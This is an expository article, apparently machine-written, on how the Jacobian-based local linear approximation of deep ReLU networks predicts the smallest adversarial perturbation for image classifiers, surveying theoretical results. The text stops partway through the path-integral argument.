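# Local linear approximation of deep networks and what it shows about robustness to small input changes

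## Replacing a network by its Jacobian at one input

A local linear approximation of a deep neural network is a linear function that has the same output and slopes as the network at one chosen input, and is used in place of the network near that input. The matrix of these slopes is called the Jacobian. Researchers use the approximation mostly to study robustness, which is whether a network keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. They can find the smallest change that alters a linear function's answer with a line or two of algebra, but usually have to search for it in a deep network. The approximation is therefore useful to the extent that the network behaves like the linear function for input changes of the size being studied.

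The networks here are classifiers, which take an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and return a raw score, or logit, for each of $K$ classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest of the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. A final step usually converts the logits to probabilities, but it preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same. For images, the input numbers are pixel intensities, and $d$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 150,528 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

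An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ chosen so that the network labels $x + \delta$ differently from $x$. Szegedy and colleagues first found such perturbations for neural networks in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues soon attributed them to networks being too linear. According to *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), the main evidence Goodfellow's group gave was that one step along the gradient is often enough to change the label.

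Whether a change $\delta$ is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$ is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. If each of the $d$ coordinates shifts by $t$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is $t$ but the $\ell_2$ norm is $t\sqrt{d}$. For example, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, attack ImageNet classifiers with changes of up to 4/255 per coordinate, which can add up to an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. Neither norm perfectly models what a person would notice, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but a limit on either one defines exactly which changes an attacker may make.

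### The Jacobian of a ReLU network

Write $J(x)$ for the $K \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of logit $i$ with respect to input number $j$. Row $i$ is then the gradient of logit $i$, the list of how fast that logit rises as each input number rises. The local linear model is

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

(Strictly this is affine, because of the constant term, but everyone calls it linear.)

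For most differentiable functions a formula like this is only ever approximate. Networks built from ReLU units are a special case. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is positive the unit is on and passes $z$ through unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Now fix an input and note which units are on. Until the input moves far enough to switch one of them, each layer of ReLUs does nothing more than multiply by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, a mask. The chain rule then gives, for a network with $L$ weight matrices,

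$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1}\, D_{L-2}(x) \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 ,$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $D_l(x)$ is that layer's mask at $x$. The biases help decide which units are on, but otherwise they drop out.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the Jacobian in this form. They call the full record of ones and zeros across all units the "activation pattern". The local linear model is exact if $x$ and $x + \delta$ share an activation pattern. A network with $m$ units has at most $2^m$ patterns, many of which correspond to no input. The patterns that do occur divide the input space into convex polytopes. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, describe how the network is a single affine map $J_x x + b_x$ on each polytope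 and how neighbouring maps agree on shared faces. The Jacobian does not exist on these faces, but they have zero volume.

Convolutions and max pooling are also piecewise affine. Walker and colleagues class transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as only approximately piecewise affine. One can still compute a transformer's Jacobian at an input, but the linear model may not be exact on any neighbourhood of that input.

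Computing the Jacobian uses the same backward pass as training. The pass starts at one output and multiplies back through the layers to the input, which gives one row of the Jacobian. The full matrix therefore takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for a single ImageNet image. Melamed and colleagues compute rows only for the 100 classes with the highest logits. When they used all 1,000 on one network, its accuracy under their attack was the same, 59.84%. Roth and colleagues find the input direction that changes the logits fastest without computing the full matrix. They alternate multiplications by $J$ and by its transpose, which takes one forward and one backward pass per round.

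There is a second way to linearise a network, and it is easy to mix up with this one. The neural tangent kernel comes from holding the input fixed and linearising in the weights $\theta$ around some starting value $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The kernel describes training by comparing two inputs through the inner product of their weight gradients, $\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')^\top$. Walker and colleagues use "linear learning regime" for training in which the kernel stays nearly constant and "feature learning" for training in which it changes. "Linear" here means linear in $\theta$. Their formula for the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network contains the on/off masks of both inputs, so even a network that trains in a perfectly linear way can change slope as a function of $x$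 where a unit switches on or off. The Jacobian $J(x)$ holds the trained weights fixed and describes how the output responds to small changes in the input.

### The first-order distance

Let $\ell$ be the predicted class at $x$ and $i$ a single rival class. The margin $m_i(x) = f_\ell(x) - f_i(x)$ is positive at $x$, and the rival scores higher than $\ell$ when the margin falls below zero. The margin gradient $g_i = \nabla f_\ell(x) - \nabla f_i(x)$ is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian.

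Under the local linear model the margin at $x+\delta$ is $m_i(x) + g_i \cdot \delta$. An attacker wants to bring this to zero with the shortest possible $\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ can lower the margin by at most $\|g_i\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it achieves that only by pointing straight against $g_i$. So the best perturbation and its length are

$$\delta = -\frac{m_i(x)}{\|g_i\|^2}\, g_i, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{m_i(x)}{\|g_i\|}.$$

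This length is the first-order distance. Melamed and colleagues read the numerator as how far the attacker has to go and the denominator as how fast the attacker can travel. If a two-class network has a single output $f$ whose sign is the label, the margin is $|f(x)|$ and the distance is $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$.

With many classes the attacker goes for whichever rival is closest:

$$r(x) = \min_{i \neq \ell} \; \frac{f_\ell(x) - f_i(x)}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\|}.$$

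For a truly linear predictor this formula is exact, and Melamed and colleagues prove it as a lemma. (The printed lemma omits the biases from the numerator and loses a minus sign. The formula above includes both, and their attack algorithm does use the full logits.) Each rival class has a hyperplane on which its logit equals that of the predicted class. These hyperplanes bound a polyhedron around $x$ in which the label does not change. In setting up an attack, *DeepFool* (2015) describes the smallest label-changing perturbation as the one that projects $x$ onto the nearest face.

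The rival class nearest to the input under the linear approximation need not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the predicted class has logit 5 and two rivals have logits 4 and 2, with margin gradients of length 0.5 and 3. Dividing each logit gap by its gradient length gives an estimated distance of $1/0.5 = 2$ to the first rival and $3/3 = 1$ to the second. This happens in practice. AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine rivals with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead rank rivals by the ratio of logit gap to gradient length. They show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed and their attack succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. This is decent evidence that the ratio ranks rivals usefully, but not that it gives accurate distances, since the ranking can be right even when the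 distances are quite wrong.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only the denominator changes. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, the best move is to push every coordinate by the full amount $t$, each in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by $t$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and the first-order distance becomes

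$$r_\infty(x) = \min_{i \ne \ell} \frac{m_i(x)}{\|g_i\|_1}.$$

Zhao shows that for a two-class linear classifier and an attacker limited in $\ell_p$ norm, the distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the $\ell_q$ norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Roth and colleagues derive the optimal perturbation for every $p$. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues call their one-step attack the "fast gradient sign method".

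The ratio of the two distances depends on how the gradient is spread over the coordinates. If all its entries have the same magnitude, then $\|g\|_1 = \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, and for ImageNet the $\ell_\infty$ distance is about 388 times smaller than the $\ell_2$ distance. If only one entry is nonzero, the two distances are equal. A network that relies on many weak features at once is therefore most vulnerable to an attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

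For ReLU networks without biases there is one more way to write the first-order distance. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the fact that such a network satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. Put that into the two-class formula and it becomes

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient. So the local linear model predicts a perturbation that is tiny compared with the input exactly when the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the input. In high dimensions a gradient pointing in a random direction almost always is, and this is the reason that random linear functions figure so heavily in the theory.

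### How wrong the linear model can be

All of this takes the slopes at $x$ and trusts them out to a distance $r(x)$. To see what that costs, take a single output $f$ (a margin will do) and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x + u$. The total change is the slope along the way, added up:

$$f(x+u) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x+tu)\cdot u \; dt .$$

The linear model uses $\nabla f(x)$ for the entire walk. Subtract its prediction from both sides, and the error is the integral of $(\nabla f(x+tu) - \nabla f(x))\cdot u$. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives the inequality that Bartlett and colleagues start from:

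$$\big| f(x+u) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot u \big| \;\le\; \|u\| \, \sup_{\|v\| \le \|u\|} \|\nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x)\| .$$

The error is at most the length of the perturbation times the largest change in the gradient within the ball of that radius. Bubeck and colleagues use the same integral to prove this bound for a step along the gradient.

Textbook versions usually make the stronger assumption that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At a fraction $t$ of the way, it has then changed by at most $Lt\|u\|$, and the integral comes to $L\|u\|^2/2$. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) makes this assumption to bound the error of a first-order expansion of its training loss. A ReLU network does not satisfy it, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches. The inequality above still holds, since it depends only on the total change in the gradient and not on how gradually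 it changes.

So the condition for a good prediction is that the gradient stays nearly constant out to the predicted distance. Bartlett and colleagues write it as

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\| \ll \|\nabla f(x)\| \quad \text{for all } v \text{ with } \|v\| \lesssim \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} .$$

To quantify "$\ll$", let $r$ be the first-order distance, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most a fraction $\kappa < 1$ of its own length within a ball of radius $r/(1-\kappa)$. By the error bound, no perturbation shorter than $r/(1+\kappa)$ can bring $f$ to zero, and a step along the gradient brings it to zero at a length of at most $r/(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the true distance lies between $0.91r$ and $1.11r$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it lies between two thirds of $r$ and twice $r$, which is still good enough for many purposes. Once $\kappa$ reaches 1, this argument no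 longer gives an upper bound.

The gradient's length enters this condition twice, because the change is measured relative to it and the radius of the ball depends on it. If the gradient at $x$ is very small, the predicted distance is very large, and the gradient must stay very small throughout a very large ball for the prediction to hold. A small gradient at the input is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own.

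*Neural Expansion* (2026) instead subtracts the error from the margin $m$, the gap between the largest logit and the next largest. If the error of the linear model along a unit direction $u$, summed over all the logits, stays below $\varepsilon$, then the network keeps its label along $u$ for a distance of at least $(m - \varepsilon)/\|J(x)u\|_1$. This lower bound is valid but conservative, because the denominator adds up the changes in all $K$ logits when only the gap between two of them matters. Choosing a valid $\varepsilon$ again requires knowing how much the gradient varies.

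### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output, whose sign is the label:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The first weight matrix has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the second is $(1, -1)$. At the point $(2, 1)$, the first layer's sums are 3 and 1, so both units are on, the mask is the identity, and the product form gives a gradient of $(1,1) - (1,-1) = (0, 2)$. At $(1, 2)$, the sums are 3 and −1, so the second unit is off, the mask removes its contribution, and the gradient is $(1, 1)$.

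| | $x = (2, 1)$ | $x = (1, 2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units on | both | first only |
| $f(x)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient | $(0, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| First-order distance | 2/2 = 1 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 |
| True distance | 1 | 2 |

The predicted perturbation from $(2, 1)$ goes straight down to $(2, 0)$. Both units stay active along this path, so the linear model is exact there, and no shorter perturbation brings $f$ to zero.

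From $(1, 2)$, the linear model predicts that the shortest step to $f = 0$ is a diagonal one to $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, of length 2.12. But moving straight down to $(1, 0)$ also reaches zero, with a step of length 2. Along this path, $f$ falls from 3 to 2 by $(1, 1)$, where the second unit switches on and doubles the slope, and then from 2 to 0 by $(1, 0)$. The linear model overstates the distance by about 6% because the mask zeroes the second unit's contribution to the Jacobian at $(1, 2)$. The diagonal step does bring $f$ to zero, but both units are off beyond that point, so continuing in the same direction keeps the output at exactly zero and never makes it negative.

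The second unit switches on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and both points are $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away from it, which is less than either predicted distance. Distance from the switch therefore doesn't explain why the prediction works at $(2, 1)$. The ball of radius 1 around $(2, 1)$ contains inputs where the gradient is $(1, 1)$ rather than $(0, 2)$, a change of 71% of its length. So the condition of Bartlett and colleagues fails at both points, yet the prediction is exact at one of them, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. Whether the prediction holds at a given input depends on whether the bend in the function creates a shorter path to the boundary, and counting the units that switch inside the ball is not enough to determine this.

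### Microscopic, mesoscopic and macroscopic distances

In a network with two hidden units, switching one unit on or off can change the gradient by as much as the gradient's own length. Practical networks have many thousands of units, and the nearest adversarial example typically lies outside the polytope that contains $x$. The linear approximation is guaranteed to be exact only inside that polytope, so the guarantee is mostly irrelevant to robustness.

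Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of distance. They normalise inputs to have length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. A macroscopic perturbation has a length comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, and a mesoscopic one is much shorter. For ReLU networks, but not for networks with smooth activations, they add a microscopic scale, at lengths that shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, where the kinks of individual units need separate treatment. In the random two-layer networks they study, the output and the gradient both have size of order 1, so the first-order distance is also of order 1. This is a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, or about one part in 388 for an input of ImageNet's dimension.

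Melamed and colleagues define the same three terms by the network's behaviour. At their microscopic scale, no ReLU switches on or off and the network is completely linear. Their mesoscopic scale is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. At the macroscopic scale, the network is highly non-linear, with complicated boundaries between the classes. The two sets of definitions are roughly consistent, but the first concerns what happens as $d$ grows, so it doesn't specify where one scale ends in a particular network.

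The accuracy of the first-order distance depends on how the network behaves at the mesoscopic scale. Both groups call a network linear at this scale if, for every perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, the gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of its length. A network with one hidden layer shows how this could hold even when many units switch on or off. If unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$, the gradient is the sum of $a_j w_j$ over the units that are on, and each switch adds or removes one term. When the switched units are a small share of the total and their terms point in unrelated directions, the terms largely cancel and the gradient changes little, but if the terms line up, it changes substantially.

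Deeper networks behave similarly. Bartlett and colleagues write the difference between the gradients at two inputs as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term contains the difference between that layer's masks at the two inputs, multiplied on either side by the weights and masks of the other layers. A mask change in an early layer therefore affects the output only through the layers above it, and whether the terms stay small depends on the weights.

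## What is proved for linear classifiers, and how it is carried to deep networks

Theorems about linear classifiers are also relevant to deep networks where the local linear model predicts a network's robustness well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reasoned this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and researchers now call their account the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

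### The dimension argument

An image stored at 8 bits per pixel holds no differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that size. Goodfellow and colleagues work out what such changes can do to a linear score $w \cdot x$. The worst change of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate raises it by

$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, d ,$$

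where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the rise is proportional to $d$. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues conjecture that deep networks are linear enough to be vulnerable in the same way as linear classifiers. Engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear functions are easy to optimise, and they tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the near-linear range. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues report error rates under their one-step attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s has an error rate of 1.6%, which a step of $\epsilon = 0.25$ raises to 99%. The same step gives an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. They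 also plot the ten logits of a maxout network along the attack direction for one digit, and the curves are visibly piecewise linear.

A one-step attack works as long as the gradient points roughly the right way, so these error rates do not show that the linear model predicts the right distance. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests the distance more directly by comparing the smallest $\epsilon$ that fools a network on individual test images with the linear prediction. The two agree for small perturbations. In the experiments of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, one-step adversarial examples lay in different linear regions from the original images, and the attack direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity between the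 two points, but the first-order distance requires only a nearly constant gradient.

### The random linear function

The dimension argument covers only the change in the score. If the score itself, $w \cdot x$, also grows with $d$, the larger change may still be too small to flip the score's sign. The size of the score can be worked out if the weights are drawn at random.

Take $f(x) = w \cdot x$, draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and fix an input of length $\sqrt d$. The score is then a sum of independent normal terms with total variance $\|x\|^2/d = 1$, so it is a standard normal number in every dimension. The squared length of $w$ is a sum of $d$ squares that average $1/d$ each, so $\|w\|$ is very close to 1. For a linear function the first-order distance is exact, and here it is

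$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \approx |f(x)| .$$

The median magnitude of a standard normal variable is 0.67, so half of all such functions change sign within a distance of 0.67 from $x$, even though the length of $x$ grows with $d$.

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the denominator is $\|w\|_1 \approx \sqrt{2d/\pi}$, and the median change per coordinate comes to $0.85/\sqrt d$.

| Input size of | $d$ | Length of $x$ | Median $\ell_2$ distance as a share of that length | Median $\ell_\infty$ distance (a typical coordinate is 1) |
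| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2.4% | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 55 | 1.2% | 0.015 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.17% | 0.002 |

Random noise changes the score far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. A perturbation of length $s$ in a random direction changes it by about $s/\sqrt d$. With $d = 3{,}072$, a change of 0.67 requires noise of length about 37, two thirds of the length of the input. This matches observations of trained networks, which tolerate noise but not adversarial perturbations of the same size.

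The random linear function isn't a classifier of anything, of course. It is relevant to trained networks only if their gradients are about as unrelated to the data as random vectors are. (Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues prove that untrained networks with random weights behave almost like it.)

### Linear classifiers that are not fragile

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the dimension argument. They point out that the change $\epsilon m d$ grows in proportion to $d$, but so does $w \cdot x$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs had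 an error rate of 2.7%. The $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. The $\ell_2$ length of the images grew by roughly the same factor, and the perturbations looked no fainter or stronger than before.

Tanay and Griffin's calculation is consistent with the table above because it applies to weights that line up with the data, whereas the random linear function describes weights that don't. The score $w \cdot x$ is a sum of $d$ terms. If the terms mostly have the same sign, the sum grows like $d$, as fast as the change an attacker can make to it. If their signs are unrelated, they largely cancel and the sum grows only like $\sqrt d$, so the attacker's change becomes larger relative to the score as $d$ increases. Enlarging an image preserves any agreement between the weights and the pixels, so the score keeps growing like $d$ if they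 lined up to begin with.

They also construct a problem in 10,000 dimensions on which a linear classifier isn't fragile. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To reach the SVM's boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, an $\ell_2$ length of about 35. A person would also call the resulting image halfway between the classes.

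The quantity that separates the fragile cases from the robust ones is an angle. Tanay and Griffin compare each linear classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. Its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. Let $D$ be the distance between the means and $\delta_c$ the angle between this vector and the weights of the classifier being studied. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, then

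$$\text{distance from a class mean to the boundary} = \frac{D}{2}\,|\cos \delta_c| .$$

This formula does not contain the dimension $d$. The dimension matters only if the weights point in a random direction, because $\cos\delta_c$ is then about $1/\sqrt d$. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) illustrates the same point with a two-dimensional space of images, where many lines separate the two classes equally well and their robustness can be compared.

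Why would training produce weights at a steep angle to the class difference? Tanay and Griffin's answer is boundary tilting. Suppose the data hardly vary along some direction $z$. A classifier can put a large weight on $z$ without affecting its scores on real data much, but the large weight rotates the boundary until it passes very close to the data. If the data are normally distributed and their standard deviation along $z$ is $s$ times that along the original weights, then tilting from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of a fraction

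$$\frac{1}{\pi}\big[\arctan(s\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(s\tan\theta_1)\big]$$

of the inputs. With $s = 1/1000$, a tilt from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of them. If $z$ is perpendicular to the class difference and the weights otherwise point along it, the same tilt brings the boundary more than six times closer to the class means.

In an experiment on MNIST, varying the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps an SVM's weights small, changed the boundary's tilt, measured as the angle between the weights and the difference between the class means. The angle was about 4° under the strongest penalty and reached about 83° (a cosine of 0.13) under weak ones. As the angle grew, the adversarial perturbations changed from smooth smears to faint high-frequency noise. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties.

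### What is left of the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin refute this claim with the counterexample of half-black and half-white images. But for linear models in particular, Goodfellow and colleagues conclude only that a model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and the counterexample does not contradict this.

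The objection also does not count against local linearity. Tanay and Griffin note that boundary tilting can occur with a perfectly flat boundary, so a network could be nearly linear around each input and still have a badly tilted boundary. They also object that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet look like faint noise. Their own experiments weaken this objection, because perturbations that look like faint noise also fool a poorly regularised linear SVM.

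They suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from tilting, and that overfitting causes the tilt. The claim about overfitting is doubtful even for their linear models. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, but its weight vector was about 86° from the mean difference, so a classifier can tilt heavily while getting better on new data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training, or training on perturbed inputs, removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

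### Linear networks that fit their targets exactly

The angle also appears in theorems by Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks*. A later version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the ICLR conference. They argue that the contrast between random noise and worst-case perturbations explains little, because almost every classifier shows it, including the best possible one. They instead compare the smallest perturbation that fools the network with the smallest one that fools an optimal classifier.

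Their optimal classifier is the minimum-distance rule, which gives an input the label of the nearest known example. This is a sensible benchmark because the robustness of any classifier is limited by the distance between examples with different labels. If two such examples are a distance $D$ apart and a classifier labels both correctly, its output must change somewhere on the line between them, so it cannot be robust to perturbations longer than $D/2$ at both.

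Theorem 1 concerns $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label and independent standard normal entries. Any two examples are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the minimum-distance rule's label doesn't change under perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{2d}/2$. The network is linear, with the identity in place of the ReLU, and on each example its logits are exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network's label can be changed by a perturbation whose length is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on $d$.

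Their proof uses a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into perpendicular directions and a triangular matrix, and shows that only the bottom-right 2 × 2 corner of the triangular matrix matters. Without biases, the whole network is one matrix. The row for class 1 gives zero on every example except $x_1$, so it is perpendicular to all the others. Similarly, the row for class 2 is perpendicular to every example except $x_2$. Both rows are therefore perpendicular to the $d-2$ examples $x_3, \dots, x_d$, so they must lie in a single plane. To give $x_1$ the class 1 and class 2 logits of $x_2$, an attacker only has to replace the part of $x_1$ that lies in this plane with the corresponding part of $x_2$.

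The full difference $x_1 - x_2$ has $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance 2. Its projection onto the plane has two such coordinates, so its root-mean-square length is 2, and an input change half that long is enough to produce a tie. For $d = 3{,}072$, the network fails at a change of length about 1, while the minimum-distance rule tolerates changes of length up to about 39.

Theorem 1 depends mostly on the requirement that the network output exact ones and zeros. For the same $d$ examples, the minimum-distance rule is a linear classifier with the logit $x_i \cdot x - \|x_i\|^2/2$ for class $i$. A linear network with biases can compute this rule. It then labels every example correctly and is about 39 times as robust as the network in the theorem, but it cannot output exact ones and zeros. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't require exact ones and zeros, so Theorem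 1 is best read as a result about interpolating fixed targets. Theorem 5 drops the requirement, but its bound is just the first-order distance for a linear network, and the bound does not imply that this distance is small.

Theorem 6 has many more examples. Take a random $d \times d$ matrix with columns $a_1, \dots, a_d$ and form every sum

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_d a_d, \qquad z_k = \pm 1 .$$

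This gives $2^d$ examples, and the label is the last sign, $z_d$. A linear network outputs the correct label as exactly $+1$ or $-1$. The other signs must not affect this output, so the network's weight vector must be perpendicular to $a_1, \dots, a_{d-1}$, which leaves only one direction. The column $a_d$ carries the label and has a length of about $\sqrt d$, but its component along the remaining direction is a single standard normal number. An attacker can reverse the network's output by changing the input by twice the absolute value of that number, even though Gao and colleagues prove that examples with opposite labels are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart. They use the term feature compression for the network's reliance on this short projection of $a_d$.

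### From linear networks to a deep network at one point

Theorem 7 replaces a deep network with its linear approximation at a point $x$. Let $x + x_1$ and $x + x_2$ be the examples of classes 1 and 2 nearest to $x$, and let $\epsilon$ be small enough that the approximation error is negligible compared with $\epsilon$. Moving from $x + \epsilon x_1$ to $x + \epsilon x_2$ adds $\epsilon v$ to the input, where $v = x_2 - x_1$. To first order, this changes the logits $f_1$ and $f_2$ by $\epsilon \nabla f_1(x)\cdot v$ and $\epsilon \nabla f_2(x) \cdot v$.

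An attacker can produce the same changes in the two logits with a smaller perturbation. The part of $v$ perpendicular to both gradients has no effect on either logit, so the attacker drops it and adds only $e = \epsilon P v$, where $P$ projects onto the plane spanned by the two gradients. This multiplies the norm of the perturbation by $\|Pv\|/\|v\|$.

To estimate this ratio, Gao and colleagues model $\nabla f_1(x)$, $\nabla f_2(x)$ and $v$ as independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The squared length of $v$ is then a sum of $d$ squared standard normals, which is a chi-squared variable of degree $d$, with mean $d$. Now hold the two gradients fixed. A vector of independent standard normals has the same distribution in any rotated set of axes, so one can choose axes with the first two in the plane of the gradients. The projection keeps just those two coordinates of $v$, and its squared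 length is a chi-squared variable of degree 2, with mean 2. Hence

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\|Pv\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{2}} ,$$

which is about 39 for $d = 3{,}072$ and 274 for an ImageNet input. This is the source of the claim that a network can be only $1/\sqrt d$ as robust as the optimal classifier. The factor varies a lot from case to case, because a chi-squared variable of degree 2 is widely spread. For $d = 3{,}072$ it falls between about 26 and 121 four times out of five.

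To change the label, the attacker needs to alter only the margin between the two logits, so the projection is onto the single direction $\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2$. The ratio $\|Pv\|/\|v\|$ is then the absolute cosine of the angle between two random vectors. Its median is $0.67/\sqrt d$, or 1.2% for $d = 3{,}072$, the same as for the random linear function.

The derivation works for any distribution of the gradients, as long as $v$ is independent of them, but it depends heavily on $\epsilon$ being small. The points $x + \epsilon x_1$ and $x + \epsilon x_2$ are then very close to $x$, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network labels them differently, or that an optimal classifier would. Real examples correspond to $\epsilon = 1$, where the linear approximation may be poor.

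### What accuracy requires of the gradient

In an accurate classifier, the gradient of the margin can't be strictly independent of $v$. The margin of class 2 over class 1, $g = f_2 - f_1$, is negative at a correctly classified example of class 1 and positive at one of class 2, so its slope along the line between them must be positive on average. The gradient must therefore point at least partly along $v$ somewhere on that line. If $\nabla g$ were independent of $v$, moving towards an example of class 2 would lower $g$ half the time.

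This component can be surprisingly small, as Theorem 1 shows. There the margin gradient is the difference between two rows of the matrix, and its inner product with the difference between the two examples is always exactly 2. The gradient has length of order 1 and the difference between the examples has length $\sqrt{2d}$, so the cosine of the angle between them is only of order $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient in that network depends on the class difference, yet the network is as fragile as if the two were independent.

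An accurate classifier can also have a cosine of 1. The minimum-distance rule does, because its margin gradient at each example points directly away from the nearest example with another label. High accuracy therefore barely constrains the cosine, which can be anywhere from order $1/\sqrt d$ up to 1. The independence assumption puts it at the fragile end of this range, and whether trained networks are there has to be measured.

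### The path-integral argument

Gao and colleagues have a second argument that puts a measured angle in place of the independence assumption. It also covers the whole distance between two examples. Let $x_2$ be an example of class 2, let $x_1$ be the closest example of another class, class 1, and let $L$ be the distance between them. Walking in a straight line from $x_2$ to $x_1$ lowers the margin $g$ by

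$$\Delta = \int_0^{L} \|\nabla g\| \cos\theta_\gamma \; d\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance walked so far and $\theta_\gamma$ is the angle between the gradient at that point and the direction from $x_1$ to $x_2$. An attacker who starts at $x_2$ and always moves straight down the gradient loses nothing to the angle. If this path has length $z$ when the margin has fallen by the same amount, then

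$$\Delta = \int_0^{z} \|\nabla g\| \; d\gamma .$$

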